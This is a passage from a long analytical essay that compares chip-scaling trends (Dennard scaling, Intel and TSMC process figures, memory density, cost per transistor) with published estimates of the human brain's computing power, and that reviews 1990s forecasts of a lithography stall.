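When the voltage stays fixed, the energy of a switch falls only with the capacitance, by a factor of s instead of s³. If the clock rate still rises by s, power per area grows by s² × s × 1/s = s², so it doubles with every step. Borkar calculated that processors had already exceeded the power per area of a hot plate's heating coil at 0.6 µm. He expected that, if the trends of 1999 continued, a processor would draw about 2,000 watts in 2010 with falling voltages and about 10,000 watts with a fixed voltage.

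Chipmakers avoided this by no longer raising the clock rate much. According to the chip company Rambus, the industry generally dates the breakdown of Dennard scaling to between 2005 and 2007. In May 2002, Intel was selling a 2.53 GHz Pentium 4. If clock rates had kept rising by a factor of 1.4 every two years, they would now be above 100 GHz. The fastest desktop processors reach about 6 GHz in short bursts.

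Even at a constant clock rate, power per area still rises by a factor of s, because the same area holds s² times as many transistors and each switch uses 1/s of the energy. A chip that must stay within its old power can run only s times as many transistors at the old speed, and the rest have to sit idle or run slowly. Engineers call the idle part dark silicon. When the voltage stops falling, the gain from a full shrink therefore drops from the classical s³ to s, or from 2.8 to 1.4.

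### What manufacturers claim for recent steps

Today's steps are also smaller than the classical ones. The table gives the companies' own figures for changing from one process to the next. The 18A figures are from Intel's June 2026 description, and the figures for its planned successor, 14A, are from Intel's *Accelerating AI and HPC with advanced technologies*. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC (2025) announced the A14 figures, and TSMC (2026) added A13 and the comparison of N2A with N3A, the automotive versions of its 2 nm and 3 nm processes.

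| Step | Density | Speed at equal power | Power at equal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical step, s = 1.4 | × 2 | + 40%, at half the power | − 64% |
| Intel 3 to Intel 18A | × 1.3 | + 18% | − 38% |
| Intel 18A to 14A (planned) | × 1.3 | + 15 to 20% | − 25 to 35% |
| TSMC N3A to N2A | not given | + 15 to 20% | not given |
| TSMC N2 to A14 (2028) | more than × 1.2 | up to + 15% | up to − 30% |
| TSMC A14 to A13 (2029) | × 1.06 | not given | not given |

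For the same chip area and power, Intel 18A gives about 1.4 times the computing of its predecessor and A14 about 1.3 times, compared with 2.8 times under classical scaling. These estimates interpolate between running the new chip at its higher speed and running it at the old speed. An 18A chip of the same area has 1.3 times as much circuitry. At 1.18 times the old speed, it does 1.3 × 1.18 = 1.53 times the computing but draws 1.3 times the power, because the speed figure assumes equal power for the same circuit. At the old speed, it does 1.3 times the computing and draws 1.3 × 0.62, or 81 percent, of the old power.

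It takes three steps like 18A to equal one classical step, since 1.4³ is about 2.7, or four steps like A14. The steps are not coming faster to compensate. Borkar counted two to three years per generation in the 1990s, and TSMC has about three years between the start of N2 production in late 2025 and A14.

These gains are also best cases. The companies are advertising to customers, TSMC writes "up to", and 14A and A14 are not yet in production. A designer may not get all the gains in the same circuit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel details 14A performance and new 'Turbo Cells'*, 14A offers three sets of ready-made circuit blocks. The tall blocks are fast but leak more current and take more room, the short ones are dense, and those in between give the most performance per watt.

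Much of the gain comes from changes other than finer printing. According to Tom's Hardware, moving the power supply to the back of the chip by itself raised 18A's density by 8 to 10 percent. The transistors' gates also now wrap all the way around thin ribbons of silicon. This gives the gates better control of the current, so the transistors leak less and work at lower voltages. Intel measured processor cores with both changes running about 30 percent faster at roughly 0.5 volts than cores with the older design. A later version, 18A-P, is 9 percent faster at the same power, or uses 18 percent less power at the same speed, with no change in density.

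Under Dennard scaling, voltage fell as transistors shrank. Lowering it still brings progress, but engineers now have to redesign the transistor to do so.

### Memory shrinks more slowly

The density figures above are mostly for logic, the circuits that calculate. A processor also needs fast memory next to its logic so that it does not have to fetch every number from another chip. This on-chip memory, called SRAM, usually uses six transistors to store one bit. Chipmakers print the same small cell millions of times and long ago packed it about as tightly as the wires allow, so the layout changes that still save space in logic do little for SRAM.

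During the 2010s, the area of a memory cell shrank by about 35 percent every two years, so memory density grew about 1.5 times while logic density nearly doubled. More recently, the shrinking almost stopped for a while. TSMC's N3E process, a 3 nm version that entered production in 2023, kept the same memory cell as the company's 5 nm process, at about 0.021 square micrometres per bit, although N3E's logic was about 1.6 times as dense.

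If half of a chip's area is logic that shrinks by a factor of 1.6 and half is memory that doesn't shrink, the new chip takes up 0.5/1.6 + 0.5 = 0.81 of the old area, so its overall density rises by a factor of only 1.23. For A14, TSMC expects a smaller gap between the density gain for logic and the gain for the whole chip. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*, the TSMC executive Kevin Zhang puts the gain at a factor of 1.23 for logic and at least 1.2 for chips that mix logic with other circuits.

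### Cost per transistor

A denser process makes transistors cheaper only if density rises faster than the cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon. In the 1990s density easily rose faster. Gwennap estimated that the Pentium's move to 0.6 µm more than doubled the cost of a wafer but cut the cost of a chip from about $320 to $150. The new wafers had 80 percent more area, and the chips were smaller, which also made each one less likely to contain a defect. He estimated that Intel got 32 working Pentiums from a new wafer, compared with five from an old one.

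After the 130 nm node, the cost of a square millimetre began to rise by about 15 percent per generation. After 22 nm it rose by 30 to 35 percent, probably because multiple patterning requires extra steps. As long as density nearly doubled, the cost of a transistor still fell by about a third. If density rises by only 1.3 times, a 30 percent cost increase cancels the saving. Transistors on A14 will therefore be cheaper than on N2 only if processing a wafer costs at most about 20 percent more. The announcements don't include prices, so outsiders cannot check this directly.

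Cost pressure did influence Intel's design, though. Moving the power wires to the back of the chip left more room for the signal wires on the front, and Intel used the room to print them less finely because it decided that finer wires weren't worth the money. Intel reports that this reduced the number of masks for two of the lowest layers of signal wiring by up to 44 percent, which helps pay for the additional layers on the back.

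### Gains that do not come from shrinking

A larger chip can also do more. The area of Intel's processors grew by about 25 percent per generation in the 1990s, according to Borkar. Little room is left for such growth, because the largest AI chips already fill the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, about 26 by 33 mm.

Manufacturers now join several chips in one package instead. TSMC is producing packages that hold 5.5 exposure fields of silicon and plans a 14-field version for 2028, which would hold about ten large processor chips and 20 stacks of memory. That is 2.5 times as much silicon, a far larger increase than any current shrink gives in the number of transistors. Intel's figures for its own packages are more than eight fields in 2026 and 12 in 2028. But the added silicon needs its own electricity and costs about as much per square millimetre as the rest, so a bigger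 package raises computing power without making each operation cheaper or more efficient.

Stacking chips mainly shortens the connections between them, which saves time and energy when data moves, but heat from the lower chip has to escape through or around the upper one. TSMC plans to stack A14 chips on A14 chips from 2029, with 1.8 times as many connections per area as in its stacks of N2 chips.

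The largest gains have come from specialised circuits and shorter numbers. Bill Dally, the chief scientist of Nvidia, broke down ten years of progress in his company's graphics processors in a 2023 talk. The peak rate at which one of them could run a neural network had risen about a thousandfold, from roughly 4 trillion to 4,000 trillion operations per second. He attributed the gain to four sources:

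| Source | Gain |
|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | × 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | × 12.5 |
| Skipping multiplications by zero | × 2 |
| Finer processes, from 28 nm to 5 nm | × 2.5 |

Shorter numbers help so much because the size of a multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. Long multiplication of two 32-bit whole numbers takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 one-bit products, while two 8-bit numbers need only 64. The complex instructions help because a processor uses energy to fetch and decode each instruction, so it uses less energy per multiplication when a single instruction starts many multiplications.

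Dally's factor of 2.5 understates the importance of finer processes. The first chip in his series had about 7 billion transistors, and the last had 80 billion in an area about 1.5 times as large. Without the higher density, so many multipliers would not have fit, however small each one was. The four factors are useful for showing where the speed came from, but we can't use them to work out how fast the chip would be if Nvidia had stayed at 28 nm.

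*Limits of Lithography* (2001), a paper from Bell Labs, attributes roughly half of the improvement in cost per function of 1990s chips to better lithography. If half is measured on a logarithmic scale, lithography accounts for a factor of ten in every hundredfold fall in cost. This is close to Moore's 1975 estimate, which gave half of the credit to finer lines and larger chips together. On the same scale, finer processes account for only about 13 percent of Dally's thousandfold gain, though he measured operations per chip, not cost.

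These proportions weaken the ceiling argument's inference from line width to computing power. If chipmakers in the 1990s had been unable to print finer lines, they would have lost much of their progress, but they could still have improved their chips in other ways. How much those other improvements help in matching a brain depends on the computation. An 8-bit multiplication is much less arithmetic than a 32-bit one, and it counts as a full operation only if the computation doesn't need the extra digits.

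## How much computing does a human brain do?

Researchers estimate the brain's computing power by asking how fast a computer would have to be to do the same work, because the brain doesn't run instructions that they could count.

A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a long fibre, the axon, whose branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. Each neuron has roughly 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, so the whole brain has 10^14 to 10^15.

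Some writers worked out the computing done by one small part of the brain and scaled it up to the whole brain. Others counted all the brain's signals, or calculated how many it has the energy to send.

### Scaling up from the retina

The retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is one of the best understood parts of the nervous system. It also does a job for which programmers had already written code. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions:

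1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina. Each one reports differences in brightness, over space or time, in one patch of the image.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one such edge or movement.
3. The retina processes about ten images per second, so matching it takes 100 × 10^6 × 10 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS.

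Nine years earlier, in *After Life*, Moravec (1989) had estimated 10^13. He started from the same 10^9 for the retina but multiplied it by only 10,000. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are smaller than average, and he chose 10,000 as a compromise. By the late 1990s he was scaling by volume alone, which raised his estimate tenfold.

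The scaling factor is the least certain part of the method. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 review by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a later estimate of 25 square centimetres and 0.16 mm. On those dimensions, the brain is only about 4,000 times as large as the retina. It also uses about 4,000 times as much energy and has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons, but it has 100,000 to a million times as many synapses. Multiplying Moravec's 10^9 by these ratios gives results from 10^12 to 10^15. If most of the computing happens at synapses, the synapse ratio is the right one, and 10^14 is at the low end of the resulting range.

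The figure of 10^9 for the retina may also be too low, because the retina does more than find edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapts to the level of light. Researchers have trained two neural networks to predict the spikes of the retina's output cells, one for salamanders and one for primates. Carlsmith estimated that these networks need about 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per cell, respectively, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions. Scaling these estimates up to the whole brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s. But predicting a cell's spikes is a different task from finding edges, and Carlsmith treats these results as very weak evidence.

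Nobody knows whether the retina is typical of the brain. Bostrom argued that, if anything, it should be more efficient than the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, because evolution has probably optimised simple tasks like edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. If so, the method overstates how much computing the brain needs. But signals in the retina flow almost entirely in one direction, and some kinds of processing found in cortical neurons don't occur there.

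Moravec used chess to check his estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS general-purpose computer, about 1/30 of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at 1/30 efficiency. This check is weak because he had no independent measurement of that efficiency. If the brain could do 10^15 operations per second, an efficiency of 1/300 would fit the match equally well. Moravec put people's ability at general calculation below one instruction per second, so efficiency varies enormously between tasks.

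### Counting signals at synapses

Bostrom got his upper figure by multiplying 10^11 neurons, 5 × 10^3 synapses per neuron, an average of 100 signals per second at each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he gave as 10^17 ops. He thought the true value could not be much higher. He thought it might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise, and a computer could replace a whole pool with something simpler.

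Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second assumes efficient programs that imitate groups of about a thousand neurons. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it allows 1,000 instructions per second for each, which he conceded is probably too few to simulate a real neuron. Bostrom pointed out that programmers might learn to write such programs only after building a whole artificial brain neuron by neuron, in which case the first one would need closer to 10^17 operations per second.

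The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar count in 1999. He assumed 1,000 connections per neuron, or 10^14 in all, each performing 200 calculations per second, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. Carlsmith lists many other counts of this kind, from about 10^12 to 10^17. They differ mainly in the assumed numbers of synapses and signals per second, so their rough agreement isn't independent support for the method.

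Some of the spread in estimates comes from how they convert bits to operations. In 1996 the nanotechnology writer Robert Freitas multiplied 10^10 neurons by 1,000 synapses each and ten firings per second to get 10^14 bits per second. He then divided by 64, the number of bits a supercomputer uses to store one number, and concluded that the brain's computing power was equivalent to about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom instead counted every bit as an operation.

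### What the brain's energy allows

The brain's energy use provides a check on these counts. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989) asked how many nerve impulses the brain has enough energy to produce. He put its power use at 25 watts, then lowered this to 10 watts because much of the energy does not go into computing.

Many axons have a fatty insulating sheath with a gap about every millimetre, and an impulse jumps from one gap to the next. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane that acts as a capacitor, and the cell must then recharge it. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts, so each jump uses ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11², or about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts can power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

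He needed the distance between synapses to convert jumps into synaptic operations. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal passes at most 100 synapses. In that time it probably travels about 100 mm, which gives one synapse per millimetre and one operation per jump. This estimate of the spacing is the weakest step, because it follows a single route through the brain and leaves out the axon's side branches. If synapses were ten times closer together, the bound would be ten times higher.

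Merkle compared the result with two other calculations. Counting 10^15 synapses at ten impulses per second gave him 10^16 operations per second. He also adapted the retina method, assuming 100 updates per second instead of Moravec's ten but scaling up by the number of neurons, and got 10^12 to 10^14. He concluded that the brain performs between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

Bostrom's count looks too high. Before he multiplies by 5 bits, it implies 5 × 10^16 signals per second, 25 times what Merkle's energy budget allows. A later calculation by Lennie, published in 2003 and cited by Carlsmith, also suggests the count is too high. It found that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body. Some neurons fire more than 100 times per second, but only briefly. Electrodes also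 tend to pick up the most active cells, which makes the average look higher than it is.

Carlsmith estimates that neurons average 0.1 to 1 spike per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic signals per second. Using 1 spike per second in Bostrom's formula lowers his upper figure from 2.5 × 10^17 to 2.5 × 10^15. Most of the gap between that upper figure and Moravec's 10^14 therefore came from an unrealistic firing rate, and redundancy has to account for only the remaining factor of 25.

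Physics gives a looser limit, but one that depends less on assumptions about biology. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for any operation that erases information. In 2016 Anders Sandberg divided the brain's 20 watts by that minimum at body temperature and found that the brain can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^22 such operations per second.

### Does one signal equal one operation?

In the simplest model, a spike that reaches a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the strength of that synapse. A computer can reproduce this with one addition. It adds all the bits of a number at once, so Bostrom's 5 bits don't require five operations.

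Carlsmith cites a 2015 estimate by Bartol and colleagues that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information, and he guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough. If he is right, it is fair to count the 8-bit operations of modern chips in full when comparing them with a brain, at least for this part of the work.

Real synapses release their chemicals only with a certain probability, and their effect on the receiving neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds. One estimate allows 40 FLOPs for that rise and fall. Carlsmith uses a high figure of 100 FLOPs per signal to cover these effects and whatever else the simple model leaves out. At 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second and 1 to 100 FLOPs per signal, modeling synapses takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

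This calculation counts operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Some simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With a step of one millisecond, that means 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, and the total number of operations depends on how many each update takes.

### Timing and dendrites

The exact timing of a neuron's inputs can also affect when it fires. Bostrom's 100 signals per second correspond to time steps of 10 milliseconds. He thought steps of 1 millisecond would be fine enough for almost everything, with exceptions such as locating a sound by comparing the two ears. Using 1-millisecond steps would have raised his estimate tenfold, but he left it unchanged because the other figures he used seemed too high.

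Researchers still disagree about how much the exact timing of spikes matters. In one large simulated network, changing a single spike among millions reorganised the firing of the whole network within half a second. Real brains keep working despite noise that shifts the timing of spikes, which suggests that they don't usually rely on very precise timing. Carlsmith guesses that getting the firing rate right is enough in many cases, though not all.

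The cost of the firing decision depends on the model of the neuron:

- A simple "integrate-and-fire" neuron adds up its inputs and fires when they pass a threshold. It takes about 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^15 for 100 billion neurons.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model uses equations for the flow of different ions through the cell membrane. It takes about a million FLOP/s per neuron, or 10^17 for the brain.

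Neither figure includes much detail about dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives most of its signals. A branch can do more than add up its inputs, and can even fire its own spikes. Carlsmith illustrates what this might add with a toy calculation suggested by Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and computing the strength of the response to a sum takes 10. The neuron needs 1,010 FLOPs without dendrites, and 1,120 with ten branches that each process 100 inputs and pass a result to the cell body.

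The increase is small because the branches form a tree, and a tree can't have more branching points than inputs. Even in the worst case, the amount of computation rises only about elevenfold. However, the comparison assumes that the simple neuron processes all its inputs at every time step. If it is instead updated only when a spike arrives, while the branches need updating every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could increase the computation by a similar factor.

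The best evidence for a much higher estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2020). They trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and needed seven layers to do it well. Carlsmith calculates that this network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the whole brain. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from the model neuron, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough.

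That result doesn't establish that the brain does 2 × 10^21 operations' worth of useful work. Beniaguev and colleagues expected that a smaller network might be enough. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system performs. Carlsmith gives the example of using a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, which isn't itself a supercomputer. The researchers proposed a direct test: teaching a single cortical neuron a task such as recognising handwritten digits. If a neuron could learn that, the high estimates would be much more convincing.

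### What simulating the biology would take

Neuroscientists who simulate brain tissue usually include far more detail than an engineer would need, because they want to understand the cells. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom discussed Blue Brain, a project by IBM and the Swiss university EPFL to simulate a small column of cortex in real time. The column was to have 10,000 detailed neurons and 10^7 to 10^8 synapses, on a machine that could perform 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops.

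The machine had about 2.3 × 10^9 FLOP/s for each neuron, so his figure corresponds to 10^10 neurons, roughly the number in the cortex. With the 10^11 neurons he uses elsewhere, it would be 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. He regarded the estimate as an upper bound in either case, because a working simulation would show that this much computing is enough, but not that the brain's abilities require it. In the same postscript, he noted that an estimate based on the early stages of hearing agreed with Moravec's 10^14.

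Other simulation estimates depend strongly on the level of detail. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, and 10^43 for a model that follows single molecules. In 2009 a group that included IBM's Dharmendra Modha estimated that simulating the human brain in real time would take more than 10^18 FLOP/s. A press report the same year quoted Modha's estimate of 4 × 10^16 FLOP/s for a computer merely comparable to the brain.

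Simulating a brain takes more than computing power. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations, and computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle. Researchers don't know which details of the cells a simulation has to include, and the estimates for the human brain are uncertain for the same reason.

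### Memory

A computer that matches the brain also has to store what the brain stores. Moravec assumed that most memory lies in the strengths of synapses and allowed one byte for each. With 10^14 synapses, that makes 10^14 bytes, or 100 terabytes. He noted that this fits a long-standing pattern in computers of about one byte of memory for every instruction per second. Bostrom also thought one byte per synapse was reasonable, and his larger synapse count implies 500 terabytes. Bostrom expected speed to be a harder problem than memory.

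One byte per synapse is a round but reasonable estimate. At 4.7 bits per synapse, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses hold about 60 to 600 terabytes. Carlsmith also cites estimates as low as a quarter of a bit per synapse, at which 10^14 synapses would hold about 3 terabytes.

A simulation may need much more memory, because it also has to record which neurons each synapse connects. One scheme from 2007 uses 120 bits to identify a synapse and its two neurons, and 8 for its state. That is 16 bytes per synapse, or 1,600 terabytes for 10^14 synapses. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich estimated that storing the synaptic strengths in his brain simulation would take 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's wiring at every time step. This used less memory but more computing, so an estimate in ops alone can understate how large a machine must be.

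### Carlsmith's review

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the brain's computing power. He gives most weight to adding up the computing needed for the brain's mechanisms: signals at synapses, the processes that determine when neurons fire, learning, and other kinds of signalling. He gives less weight to scaling up from a part such as the retina. He uses the physical limit on energy as an upper bound and briefly discusses a method based on how much information moves around the brain.

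Synapses and firing decisions each require between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, but many of these changes are slow. Several experts expected learning to take about as much computing as running the network, as it does with the usual training method for artificial neural networks. The brain's non-neuronal cells also respond to signals. There are about as many of them as neurons, but they use far less energy, so Carlsmith doubts that they add much computing.

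His overall range is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to do everything the brain does, and sees a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is necessary. The top of his range matches Bostrom's figure, although he assumes far fewer signals per second and far more arithmetic per signal than Bostrom does.

People already disagreed in 1989 about what such a number means. In an online exchange that June, Thomas Donaldson wrote that he might doubt Merkle's figure by a factor of ten, but that its significance was the more important question. Merkle (1989) replied that hardware able to outperform the brain would exist in the not-too-distant future. Carlsmith is more careful, and compares his task to counting the bricks in an old bridge. A builder can learn from the count how many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might need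 fewer.

Estimating the brain's computing power by counting its mechanisms can give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith notes that someone who didn't know how an Nvidia V100 processor worked could use the same approach and get 2 × 10^19 operations per second, when the chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate can also be too low if the model leaves out something essential. Carlsmith has no training in neuroscience, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

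His figure also covers only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computing in total. For example, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOPs to classify a picture took about 10^19 to train.

The uncertainty matters for the ceiling argument because estimates of 10^13 and 10^17 differ by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. At Bostrom's rate of one doubling every eighteen months, that is 20 years of progress. The same halt in chip scaling could therefore come well after computers had matched the brain on the lower estimate, but well before they had matched it on the higher one.

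### The estimates side by side

Results are in operations per second unless the table gives another unit.

| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1989 | Retina, scaled by a compromise between neurons and volume | 10^13 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Retina, scaled by neurons | 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Energy of nerve impulses | at most 2 × 10^15 |
| Merkle | 1989 | Synapses × 10 impulses per second | 10^16 |
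| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Memory, one byte per synapse | 10^14 bytes |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits | 10^17 (exact product 2.5 × 10^17) |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Connections × 200 calculations per second | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 2005 | Simulation in the detail of Blue Brain | 2 × 10^19 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Simulation, from populations of neurons to single molecules | 10^15 to 10^43 |
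| Sandberg | 2016 | Physical minimum energy per operation | at most 1.6 × 10^22 |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Review, mainly of the cost of the brain's mechanisms | 10^13 to 10^17; 10^15 probably enough |

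## Why did some writers in the 1990s expect chips to stall below the brain?

In the 1990s many engineers thought optical lithography had only a few generations left, and no replacement was ready. The writers who predicted a stall mostly took this forecast from the industry. They added their own views of how long a replacement would take, and one also put the brain's computing power a thousand times above Bostrom's high estimate.

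### What engineers expected of light

In 1991, commercial chipmakers were printing lines narrower than 0.8 µm. According to Physics Today's *Industry Gambles on Electron Synchrotrons for X‐Ray Lithography* (1991), some promising innovations might take optical lithography below 0.25 µm. Lines that narrow would be enough for 16- and 64-megabit memory chips, but chips of 256 megabits or more would probably need soft x-rays. Researchers had already been working on x-ray lithography for nearly 20 years.

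In his 1995 lecture to lithographers, Moore doubted that conventional optics would work comfortably even at 0.18 µm. Beyond that, he did not see "any way that conventional optics carries us any further." He admitted that some people in the industry, himself included, had once said the same about 1 µm. He thought this time was different because, below 0.2 µm, chipmakers would have to use radiation that almost all materials absorb.

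The Semiconductor Industry Association's roadmap, as Moore presented it, was more optimistic and kept chip density on its historical trend until 2010. But such a roadmap sets targets that the industry may not yet know how to meet. Moore ended his own cost projections at 0.18 µm and called everything beyond that "terra incognita".

Moore worried about cost at least as much as optics. The plants under construction in 1995 would each cost more than $2 billion, and he expected work on a $3 billion plant to start by 1998. Chip sales had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 1 percent around 2005 and 10 percent around 2025, but Moore would have been surprised if they went much above 1 percent. He concluded that plant costs could not keep rising faster than revenue for long, and that the money available would eventually determine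 how fast chips improved.

His figures are less alarming if we divide the price of a machine by the number of features it prints. Between 1968 and the late 1990s, the price rose about a thousandfold, while the number of wafers a machine processed per hour hardly changed. But each wafer had 16 times the area, and lines had shrunk from 10 µm to 0.25 µm, so 1,600 times as many features fit in the same area. The machine cost per feature therefore fell by a factor of about 26, although this does little to help a company that cannot raise $3 billion.

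Moore soon became more optimistic about optics. When Gibbs interviewed him for Scientific American around 1997 (*Gordon E. Moore*), he thought light could print 0.18 µm features and probably 0.13 µm ones. He expected the 0.13 µm generation to need 193 nm lasers and something like phase-shift masks, which Intel had so far avoided.

Researchers also expected transistors themselves to stop working usefully once their smallest features shrank below 0.1 µm, according to *Technologies and Designs for Electronic Nanocomputers* (Montemerlo, Love et al., 1996). The obstacles included strong electric fields, heat and electrons leaking through thin barriers. The best commercial chips at the time had features of about 0.35 µm.

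The programmer Hal Finney predicted "a big wall in computer technology" within ten years because of the electric fields in chips. Sullivan (1997), in *Moore says Moore's Law to hit wall*, quotes his reasoning. The electric field is the voltage divided by the distance, and the chemistry of silicon keeps the voltage from falling below a certain value, so the field grows as features shrink. Finney saw no practical replacement for silicon.

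Sullivan answered with a news report of a talk that Moore had given the week before. Moore now expected the size of atoms to set the limit, but not for at least five more generations. At the usual shrink of 30 percent per generation, five generations would reduce feature sizes from 0.25 µm to about 0.04 µm. The report also mentioned a study that put the physical limit at 2017. Sullivan pointed out that people in manufacturing had already predicted the end of Moore's law several times.

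Optical limits and transistor limits affect the ceiling argument differently. Chipmakers can get past an optical limit by using another printing method to keep shrinking the same transistors, but if the transistors themselves stop working at smaller sizes, someone has to invent a different kind of switch.

### The candidates to replace light

In August 1995 James Donald listed the possible successors, with a rough cost for each, on Cypherpunks, a mailing list mainly about cryptography (Donald 1995, *Re: (Fwd) 1995 Nanotechnology Conference*). Moore discussed a similar list with Gibbs and called the options "equally unattractive". The table combines the two lists.

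| Method | Cost, according to Donald | Problems, according to Moore |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | Plants costing $20 billion or more | Masks very hard to make and align |
| Electron beams | Little increase in plant cost, but far lower output | Slow, and slower still for finer patterns |
| Ion beams | Plants a few times as expensive as in 1995 | "A lot of problems", which he did not specify |
| Pressing the pattern on with a flexible stamp | Much cheaper plants | Not discussed |
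| EUV | Not discussed | New mask, new resist, mirrors and a vacuum |

Donald's $20 billion estimate was for using x-rays from a synchrotron, a particle accelerator in which circling electrons give off radiation. That is about seven to ten times what Moore expected a plant to cost in the late 1990s.

Moore's main objection to x-rays was the mask. X-ray lithography has no lens to shrink the image, so the mask has to be as fine as the chip. It also has to be thick enough to absorb x-rays, which makes its features much taller than they are wide. Moore recalled that x-rays had once been the expected method for 0.5 µm, and that their supporters by then hoped to use them at 0.13 µm.

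Electron beams were already slow, and finer patterns give the beam a longer total path to trace. Engineers were trying to speed up the process with square and rectangular beams, which can print a larger area at once. As a fallback, Moore suggested drawing only one or two of the finest layers with electrons and printing the rest with light.

He was most hopeful about EUV, which he thought might take lithography as far as the materials allowed. Mirrors for 13 nm light already existed. Nobody had a suitable resist, but he suspected a good organic chemist would find one. Intel was trying to organise a consortium to find out whether the method was practical.

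Donald liked the flexible stamp best. He thought it could eventually make wires one atom thick and might let people make chips in a garage again. He noted that none of the methods on his list worked yet, despite very large investments.

### May and Donald expect a slowdown

Donald's list was part of an argument about whether progress would stop. J. Kent Hastings, a subscriber, had supposed that in about 20 years only nanotechnology could keep computers improving at the usual rate, and asked whether hardware would otherwise "just come to a grinding halt". May (1995), replying under the same subject line, did not expect nanotechnology to help. He knew Moore and Eric Drexler, the best-known advocate of building things atom by atom, and he thought the field was essentially as far from success as in 1985. Nobody had yet built even the simplest logic device from molecular gears.

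May also expected Moore's law to slow down, mainly because of cost. A new plant cost about $1.5 billion, up from about $50 million a couple of decades earlier. If that growth continued, he wrote, one plant would cost as much as the gross national product by about 2020. His own figures don't support that date. US gross national product was around $7 trillion, nearly 5,000 times the cost of a plant, and at a growth rate of 30-fold in about 20 years, plants would take about 50 years to become that expensive. His point about cost doesn't depend on the date, however, because companies would stop building plants long before one cost that much.

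Donald added that optics would also limit chip scaling. Chipmakers had always printed with light, but lenses and phase-shift masks stop working when the wavelength is too short for the light to refract. He put the limit for light that lenses can bend at 0.3 to 0.15 µm. Intel was already at 0.35 µm, so that limit was at most a few generations away.

He was right that lenses fail at short wavelengths, but he was too quick to infer the finest line from the wavelength. With 193 nm light, a half-pitch of 0.15 µm corresponds to a k1/NA of 0.78, while a dry lens with an NA of 0.93 can in theory reach 0.27. Even if no shorter wavelength had been usable, the lens and the process could still have improved a lot. He also assumed that the next method would be "non optical", which overlooks the possibility of projecting an image with mirrors.

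Donald made a mild version of the ceiling argument. He predicted only a delay, "a slight hiccup or a major hesitation," while plants switched to another printing method, and he thought the other methods were much closer to working than nanotechnology. He never mentioned the brain or claimed that hardware would stay below it.

### Leitl and Yudkowsky argue about steady doubling

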